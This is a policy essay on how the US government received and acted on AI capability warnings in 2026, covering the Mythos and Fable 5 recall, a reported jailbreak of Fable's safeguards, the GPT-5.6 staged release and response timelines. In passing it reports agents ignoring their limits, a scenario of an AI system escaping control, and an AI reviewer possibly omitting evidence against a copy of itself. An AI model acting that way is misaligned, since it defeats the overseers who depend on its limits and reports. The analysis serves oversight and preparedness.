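Employees sometimes know about a danger before their company is ready to report it. A member of the team that saw agents on the internet in May could, in principle, have told a government office two months before the public heard. California already lets both employees and companies send confidential incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, though trade secrets may be removed before the reports reach the governor and legislature (CalMatters, 2025). The European Commission has a whistleblower tool and can interview a company's staff during an investigation (Fortune, 2026).

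Hastings-Woodhouse would add an internal channel for technical staff who think a safety risk is going unaddressed. The channel would have to resolve each complaint, and a representative would speak for the employee to keep their name secret. If that failed, the law would protect anyone who reported the risk outside the organisation and reasonably believed that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. The standard in a 2013 US defence law, a "substantial and specific danger", is harder to meet. In May, an OpenAI employee could have shown that agents were ignoring their limits, but not that the agents were about to attack a particular company.

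Many employees seem willing to speak, as the sources who talked to Axios in November did. But because those sources went to a journalist, officials learned of their fears when the public did and received no test results to check them against.

A whistleblower also has to realise that something is wrong, and the on-call staff who let the June test continue evidently did not think the problem was serious. Problems may become harder to recognise as research is automated. When AI agents run the experiments and write up the results, fewer employees examine the evidence, and those who do may rely on the agents' account of it.

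## What US officials did when told of dangerous capabilities in 2026

An early report is useful only if officials respond sensibly. The US government had several chances to do so in 2026: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later that month. The companies told officials about these models before release, though no federal law required them to report what the models could do. These cases are the closest thing so far to a real test of capability notices.

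### Mythos Preview: from the first warning to June

The exact date of Anthropic's first warning is not public. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported on 10 April that the company had alerted officials at least a month earlier. That would put the warning at about 10 March or earlier, no more than two weeks after Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February. The warnings became public on 29 March, when Axios reported that Anthropic was privately telling top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

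Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. A company official told Bloomberg anonymously that Anthropic had by then briefed senior officials across the government, including staff at CISA and CAISI, on how the model could help both attackers and defenders. The Miami Herald ran the Bloomberg story as *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*.

The White House had started to react about a week before the announcement, when Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies about the security of their models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). The fullest account of the alarm inside the White House is *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a May *Wall Street Journal* report reposted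 by Sarkariforms. It describes an April call that followed a White House briefing. Vance told chief executives on the call that the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments were not equipped to handle such attacks. Both reports may describe the same call, although they date it slightly differently and name different participants.

On 7 April, about four weeks after the first warning, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported. They urged the banks to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting and said the bankers "were in town for meetings that day", according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned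 Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

Government agencies took longer to get the model. Ten days after Bessent told the banks to use it, his department was still seeking access. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, that CISA did not have the model either, although Anthropic had briefed the agency. The NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA's lack of access mattered because security teams at power plants and hospitals often look to the agency for guidance on which threats to deal with first.

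On 14 April, the White House budget office told agencies by email that it was setting up protections so they could begin using Mythos. At the end of the month, the White House was discussing possible guidance with companies from several industries. Yet on 10 June, agency technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*.

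A dispute over who was in charge was probably one reason for the delay. The White House had given the lead to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure, according to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

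Meanwhile, the administration asked Anthropic to delay giving Mythos to more companies and organisations that manage critical digital infrastructure. One reason for caution was that unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside vendor, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. But the pause also kept the model from defenders who could have used it to find and repair flaws, as Bessent had asked the banks to do.

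President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary early access on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement and about 12 weeks after the first warning. He had called off an earlier signing roughly three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, blamed this on the lack of any reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI. They warned on 26 May that in an emergency the country would have only what a White House under political pressure could "cook up in short order", and such an emergency came 17 days later.

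### What the tests on classified systems found

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a hearing that an Anthropic model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. An unnamed official gave a more limited account on 23 June, saying the model had identified vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

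A model that finds a weakness gives defenders something to repair, but an attacker may still be unable to exploit it. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so an outsider would first need a way in. If Warner's version is right, the model also exploited the weaknesses it found, which is harder than finding them. How alarming that would be depends on how much access the testers gave the model at the start and how much they helped it. The NSA declined to comment.

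On either account, early access succeeded in these tests. Government staff used an unusually capable model on systems the developer could not have tested, and learned about weaknesses in their own networks.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as a version of Mythos safe for general use, with safeguards that were supposed to stop it from helping with hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) report most of the events below.

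| Date in June (Eastern Time) | Days since release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 0 | Anthropic releases Fable 5; it has told the government of its plans several times, and officials have not objected |
| 11 June | 2 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a way around the safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | 3 | By Anthropic's account, officials call and give it 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down |
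| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | 3 | Anthropic receives the written directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | 3 | Both models are offline for all customers |
| 14 June | 5 | Anthropic's senior technical staff are in Washington to meet officials |
| 16 June | 7 | Talks end with the restrictions still in place |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, but by either account it was less than a day. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had no sign before Friday that the government considered Fable a security threat. An administration official told Axios that staff had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

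Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the directive in a letter. He barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

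Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on his letter, which News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic understood that the reason was a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. CyberScoop writes that the administration reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

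Officials already had doubts about Anthropic's judgement when the Amazon report reached them. According to a *Washington Post* report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

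### Was the jailbreak serious?

Anthropic promised to comply with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the jailbreak technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible, but no tester had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

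Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press. They also thought it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools while adversaries were advancing.

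The signatories' point about the jailbreak is convincing. If a cheaper model gives the same help without a jailbreak, blocking Fable does little to stop an attacker. It is less clear that the Mythos models were unexceptional. The NSA had probably seen results on classified systems that most of the signatories had not, and an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the bar Mythos set. If so, a small weakness in Fable's safeguards was more worrying than the demonstration suggested, because someone might build on it to reach the capabilities those safeguards were meant to block. The government could have made this argument to Anthropic in a classified briefing. Anthropic reported that it had received only verbal evidence.

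### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for an export, effective immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he cited. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not identify any such use. The second, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

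The larger problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if it involves a "release" of the technology. A Fable user sends questions and receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on huge numbers of the original's answers. The essay responds that the deemed export rules already exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

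Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Anthropic obeyed within five hours of receiving the letter, so the government never had to test its authority against a developer that refused. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Reviewers might have noticed that the rule concerned certain countries while the ban covered all foreigners.

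### The reversal

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, but Fable 5 stayed offline. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" in talks and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future releases. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the list included major US firms and government agencies.

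Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that customers regained access on 1 July.

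Officials may have reversed course because they obtained better safeguards during the 18 days, or because they learned that the original danger was smaller than they had thought. Politico reported during the talks that the two sides were planning a joint framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which fits either explanation. Such a framework would have given officials a way to assess Amazon's report if it had existed before 12 June.

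### The request about GPT-5.6

The government took a different approach with OpenAI. On 24 June, 12 days after the directive, Sam Altman told his staff that officials had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. The government would approve customers one by one during this preview. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, this was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of conversations with Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI agreed, according to Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*.

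This was a better way to use early notice. Nobody lost a tool they relied on, and trusted partners could start looking for flaws before the public got the model. But approving every customer gave officials a lot of control that the executive order had not granted, and let them favour some companies over others.

The request is also hard to call voluntary so soon after the directive. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. The threat might encourage companies to cooperate, but Anthropic's experience could discourage them, since the company had kept the government informed and still lost its best models for 18 days.

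### Attention, understanding, decision and execution

The government responded quickly, but critics have some grounds for calling its response improvised. Qoshe's *Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026), a copy of an article in The Hill, describes a response across several agencies "within days" of the White House learning about Mythos. In June, officials went from Amazon's warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the administration had rescinded Executive Order 14110, then had to react to the kind of risk that the order's reports were meant to reveal.

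Officials did best at paying attention to the warnings. Within about a month of the first one, the Vice President, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve were all involved. This was partly luck, since the bankers happened to be in Washington on 7 April and Jassy first mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about another subject. A clearinghouse with a duty officer would get warnings to the right person more reliably.

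The evidence on how well officials understood what they were told is mixed. NSA and CAISI staff had worked with Mythos directly, and the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Kessler testified that the June decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". But officials raised no objection on 9 June, then demanded a withdrawal on 12 June after hearing about a kind of jailbreak that Anthropic had told everyone to expect. According to press accounts, they then asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can currently build. This suggests that the people making the decision either did not hear what the testers knew or were not persuaded by it.

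The administration moved slowly in the spring, taking about 12 weeks to produce a voluntary process, then acted hastily in June, bypassing that process ten days later. Responsibility was also scattered. Amazon took its warning to the Treasury, the Commerce Secretary signed the directive, and Cairncross and CAISI were each holding technical meetings in Washington. The outcome depended heavily on who contacted whom, because there was no agreed test for a dangerous jailbreak and no agreed decision-maker.

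Officials did best when they only had to call a meeting or stop something. They warned the banks on the day of the announcement and got two models taken offline in an evening. They did much worse at putting Mythos to use across the government. The directive also cut off Americans and allies who were using the models to secure their own systems. No published account shows that the directive prevented an attack, though a prevented attack might leave no public evidence.

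### What the cases cannot show

All of these cases concern hacking, which is probably the easiest kind of dangerous capability for the US government to handle. The NSA already employed experts who could test the models, banks had security teams, and software makers knew how to issue patches. Biological dangers cannot be fixed as quickly, and no agency is the obvious one to lead the response to a model that automates AI research.

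The cases also come mostly from Anthropic, which had an unusual relationship with the government. It was in court over the "supply chain risk" label while it was briefing officials about Mythos. That dispute may have made the administration harsher in June, or made Anthropic more eager to share information in the spring. OpenAI's gentler treatment could reflect better relations, a safer model or lessons from the Fable episode, and a single comparison is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

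Outsiders had used these models or soon would. Amazon found the jailbreak because it could test Fable, and export controls worked because Anthropic had customers to cut off. If a developer kept a dangerous model for its own researchers, officials would have to rely on the developer's account or their own testers, and export controls would achieve little.

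## Whether officials could absorb a notice and act within weeks

In 2026, American officials got two AI models taken offline in an evening but needed about 12 weeks to produce a voluntary testing process. Whether a response to a notice is fast enough depends on how much time the danger leaves officials to read the report, check it, argue about it and carry out whatever they decide.

### Six stages and a deadline

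A government has to get through six stages after a developer sends a capability notice. An office receives the notice and judges how urgent it is, which is called triage. Government scientists check the finding. Staff brief the people with the authority to act, those people decide, and agencies and companies carry out the decision. If the stages follow one another, the response succeeds only when

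receipt + triage + checking + briefing + decision + execution < window

The window for officials to act runs from the notice until someone uses the model's new ability to cause serious harm or a rival developer reaches the same ability, whichever comes first. Each day the developer delays its notice shortens the window by a day.

Recent government tests suggest how long a rival might take to match a new model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released on 16 June, was similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December. Its developer was therefore about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so its release made that level of hacking ability publicly available. American rivals probably lag by less.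 In May, the think tank IFP described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos as part of the same jump in hacking ability, although a White House official said in June that no other model had matched Mythos.

Suppose a developer reports an unreleased model that can hack at an expert level, and officials have 120 days before a rival releases something similar. All the figures in the table are assumptions. The slow case uses the 45 days of checking from the earlier biological example and the 90 days that researchers often give manufacturers to fix a software flaw.

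| Stage | Fast case (days, assumed) | Slow case (days, assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | 1 | 3 |
| Triage | 1 | 10 |
| Independent checking | 14 | 45 |
| Briefing | 2 | 14 |
| Decision | 3 | 42 |
| Execution | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 51 | 204 |
| Compared with a 120-day window | 69 days to spare | 84 days late |

Execution takes longest in both cases because many organisations have to repair their software. Even if officials in the slow case checked the finding and made their decision as quickly as in the fast case, they would save 70 days but still finish two weeks late.

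They would do better to start repairs as soon as triage ended, while the scientists were still checking. The repairs would then finish on day 103, with 17 days to spare. Starting early makes sense for precautions that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as repairing software. It makes less sense for shutting down a product that hospitals rely on.

If a model does most of its developer's research, only one company has to act, so execution might take two days. The totals fall to 23 days in the fast case and 116 in the slow one, with checking and decision taking 87 of the 116. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research, which would be long enough in the fast case but not in the slow one.

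### Receipt and triage

American nuclear power plants show how quickly these two stages can happen. Under federal rules that grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant staff have 15 minutes from the first signs of an emergency to classify it at one of four levels. They then have another 15 minutes to tell state and local authorities, and must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of declaring the emergency. They have four or eight hours to report many less serious events to the NRC.

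Staff can meet these limits because each plant's emergency plan lists the instrument readings and other conditions that correspond to each level of emergency, so they don't have to work out from scratch how serious a problem is. Duty officers at the NRC's operations centre answer calls at any hour. Plants also hold a full exercise with outside authorities at least every two years, so the people who take the call have practised what to do next.

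An AI clearinghouse could copy the staffed desk and the rehearsals. Fixed categories would work well for some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, which a company could classify within minutes of confirming it. They would work less well for capabilities, because no instrument measures how much a model would help someone make a weapon. A developer and the clearinghouse could agree in advance which test scores put a model in which category. This would cause some false alarms and miss any ability that nobody had thought to test, but it would avoid days of argument over wording.

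Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, which is a little over four full-time jobs, or perhaps six after allowing for holidays and training. Six people would be 40 per cent of the staff that Kraprayoon and colleagues budgeted for their whole clearinghouse. Training staff at an existing hotline, such as CISA's or the FBI's, would be cheaper.

Somebody also has to be responsible for passing the report on. Kraprayoon and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the Commerce bureau that received reports under Executive Order 14110 was not responsible for coordinating a response, lacked the resources to do so, and shared little with the rest of government. A notice could therefore have reached the bureau on time without being passed on to other agencies.

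### Checking the developer's finding

In the United States, much of the checking would fall to CAISI, now officially abbreviated CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead unclassified tests of dangers such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. That list doesn't include automated AI research, the danger officials have least experience judging.

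CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published a summary nine days later. This is one of the few public measurements of how long government testing takes, and it falls between the two assumed cases. Testing an unreleased American model might take longer, since the testers could download GLM-5.2 and run it without the developer's help. But they also tested general ability and safeguards, which they could postpone in an emergency to finish sooner.

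Part of the delay comes from the testing itself. IFP explains that testers have to try different tools and instructions to find out what a model can do at its best. They also read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

CAISI has little money for this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year. Earlier estimates of $15 million included part of a loan for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2026 ended in September. CAISI does not appear to publish its staff numbers, but IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for at most 28 of them.

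If half of those 28 people were free to check notices, and each check needed eight of them for 22 days, CAISI could handle only one notice at a time, or about 16 a year. That would cover the six reports a year under the higher reporting threshold in the earlier example, but not the 23 under the lower one. If two developers sent notices in the same week, one would wait three weeks for its check to begin.

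Britain has much more capacity. The AI Security Institute lists £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several weaknesses in their latest models but credited CAISI with none. CAISI might have reported findings that the companies left out, but the result is unsurprising given the difference in resources. AISI does not publish a standard testing time. It also needs access to a model to test it, and it lost that access for a time in the autumn.

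IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to run basic tests and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The President requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. More money would not help CAISI act on a notice that arrived next month, because recruiting specialists takes time. CAISI also lacks stable leadership. The government removed one director within days of hiring him in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs CAISI on an acting basis.

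### Getting the result to the people who decide

A correct test result helps only if the official making the decision receives and understands it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, and that its director was briefed on what the model could do. The tests appear to have had little influence on the decision, and faster testing would not have changed that.

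Wasil, Smith and colleagues described this problem two years earlier in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). They used three scenarios to examine whether the US government would learn of the danger, inform senior officials and respond in time. In the first, an AI system speeds up its developer's research tenfold and then escapes control. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards that stop it from helping to make biological weapons.

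The study found gaps at every step. Executive Order 14110, then still in force, required companies to report the results of safety tests, but not worrying abilities that staff noticed during development without a formal test. A junior official who heard of one might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might dismiss the news because a model that is good at AI research does not sound like a national security threat. Even officials who took it seriously had few plans for responding.

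Scenarios can identify where a response could fail, but they can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Still, the 2026 dispute over who was in charge of the response to Mythos supports part of the analysis.

The administration has since tried to bring the testers closer to the decision-makers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to the White House's technology and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The change could cut days from the briefing stage. According to the Associated Press, critics fear that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that had happened.

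Secrecy also slows briefings. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) writes that clearing company staff to hear classified information will remain slow, and that only US citizens are eligible. Neither CAISI nor AISI appears to publish how many of its staff hold clearances. If the only person who understands a test result can't join officials' discussion of it, someone else has to explain it, and details get lost.

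### Practising the decision

RAND, an American research organisation, has published the largest set of exercises on AI crises. In its "Day After" games, players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on national security. Each scenario centres on an immediate crisis that is also a sign of more powerful AI to come. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 two-hour sessions of nine scenarios over about a year. These totalled more than 1,400 player hours, an average of 13 to 14 players per session.

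Two of the scenarios are most relevant to capability notices. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four sessions of "Robot Insurgency", in which players wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, describe ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. Their scenario begins when the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic.

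Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three similar games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each game, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet and had to respond to criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

The players' request for a plan written in advance fits the time calculation, since with a plan, officials wouldn't need to invent a response during the decision stage. But these games are weak evidence of how long a real response would take. The crisis has already begun when play starts, and all the players get the same account of it. They don't have to receive, triage or check a notice, and after two hours they make a recommendation that nobody has to carry out.

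IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation closer to what officials would face after a capability notice. Participants played separate US departments and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. They had to judge incomplete information and coordinate while the situation changed.

Practice in sharing information with AI developers does not guarantee an agency access to a new model. CISA held its first AI security exercise in June 2024, a four-hour session with more than 50 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records a second exercise. Both dealt with security incidents and did not cover how an agency obtains a new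 model. In April 2026, CISA still did not have access to Mythos two weeks after Anthropic announced it.

An unannounced drill would be a better test. A developer could send the clearinghouse a realistic but fictional notice on a Friday evening, and observers could record when someone read it, when testers could start work and when a person with authority made a decision. A few such drills would replace most of the assumed figures in the table with measured ones.

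### Notice without action

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic shows how governments can waste a warning. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if it might be an international emergency. The country makes the assessment with a short questionnaire, which covers, for example, whether the outbreak is unusual and could spread across borders.

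WHO picked up reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and alerted its member states on 5 January. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree whether the outbreak was an international emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, when the virus had reached 18 countries outside China. Many governments then waited to see what would happen, and by 11 March there were cases in 114 countries. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month.

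The regulations have categories and deadlines, as the American reactor rules do, but they lacked an agreed response for the governments receiving the notice. A reactor alarm sets off a local plan that officials have practised, whereas WHO could only recommend measures, and each government had to decide for itself what the declaration required.

Countries that had prepared did better with the same warning. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. Its officials met test manufacturers on 27 January 2020 and approved the first commercial test on 4 February. In the United States, the health agency's test kits were faulty, and regulators did not broadly allow other laboratories to use their own tests until 29 February.

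The comparison between Covid-19 and AI has limits. The early information from China was incomplete, and Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January 2020, so poor notice also delayed the response. An outbreak becomes more visible each day, whereas a dangerous model inside a company may show no outward sign, which would make it even easier for officials to wait.

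### What preparation could save

Agreed response plans would probably save the most time. Wasil and colleagues suggest simple flowcharts that show what triggers a response, what to do first and whom to call at the AI companies, their computing suppliers and the security agencies. A plan for models that can hack could call for software repairs to start early, which would let the response finish on time in the slow case. But a plan can be wrong, and officials may follow it after the facts have changed, so it should require a new decision once the scientists have finished their work.

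Regular briefings would help officials understand a notice when it arrived. IFP describes current briefings as infrequent, high-level and sanitised. Wasil and colleagues propose that officials interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month. Officials would ask about the most impressive and most worrying abilities of the company's models, the company's safety plans and culture, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Similar interviews take place in nuclear power and aviation.

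After a researcher notices something, the next monthly interview is about two weeks away on average, compared with six weeks for the next quarterly report. An interview can also bring out a suspicion that nobody has tested. Researchers may be guarded, especially if the company chooses who speaks or sends a lawyer. Even so, officials who had heard for six months that AI was taking over a company's research would need much less persuading when the formal notice came.

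Hersman wants a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where cleared government and company staff would share secret information, test models and hold exercises. It would rely on a small core of cleared experts. Others would get permission to hear a particular secret once, or receive a version with the most sensitive details removed. Hersman would start with biological threats. Companies may hesitate to warn officials about these, because rules against spreading weapons knowledge could expose a company to penalties for passing on what its model revealed. Lawyers could settle these legal questions in advance, but would struggle to do so in the first days after a notice.

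Cleared staff and standing briefings might cut the briefing stage in the slow case from 14 days to two. A round-the-clock desk would save another day or two. These savings are small when the window is four months long, but they could be decisive if a model were escaping control. In the research scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, a system goes from assisting scientists to far surpassing them within a few days to a few months.

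AI could shorten the time needed to check test records. A specialist who reads 30 pages an hour would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read 6,000 pages. If an AI system picked out the 600 most important pages, the specialist could read them in 20 hours. The system might miss important evidence, however, or leave out evidence against a copy of itself. Testers could reduce these risks by using another developer's model and reading a random sample of the pages it rejected.

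### Which decisions fit into weeks

With a plan in place, officials could act within days of a notice. They could ask the developer to limit who uses the model and guard its weights more closely, send government testers, and ask other developers to test their own models for the same ability. These steps need a few phone calls and the companies' agreement, and officials can easily reverse them.

Within a few weeks, officials could choose which banks, utilities and software makers should get a hacking model first, and have the worst flaws repaired. They could warn companies that make DNA and agree on temporary changes to their screening. They could also ask a developer to postpone a release, as they did with GPT-5.6, though the developer could refuse.

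It is harder to say how quickly officials could halt a model's use inside a company. Wasil and colleagues' plan for responding to an intelligence explosion includes stopping development, securing the weights and convening experts in the first 48 hours. The company could stop within a day if it agreed. If it refused, officials would have no clear federal law to rely on, and a court case over their use of some other power could easily take too long to avert the danger.

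Other decisions would take months or years however well officials had prepared. Congress cannot normally write and pass a law within four months, as the stalled bills of 2026 show. Developing a new vaccine, reaching an agreement with China and moving frontier research into a secure government project would also take too long. Wasil and colleagues estimate that such measures take "weeks to years", but the lower end seems realistic only for a first meeting. A capability notice can start this work sooner, but officials still could not finish it in four months.
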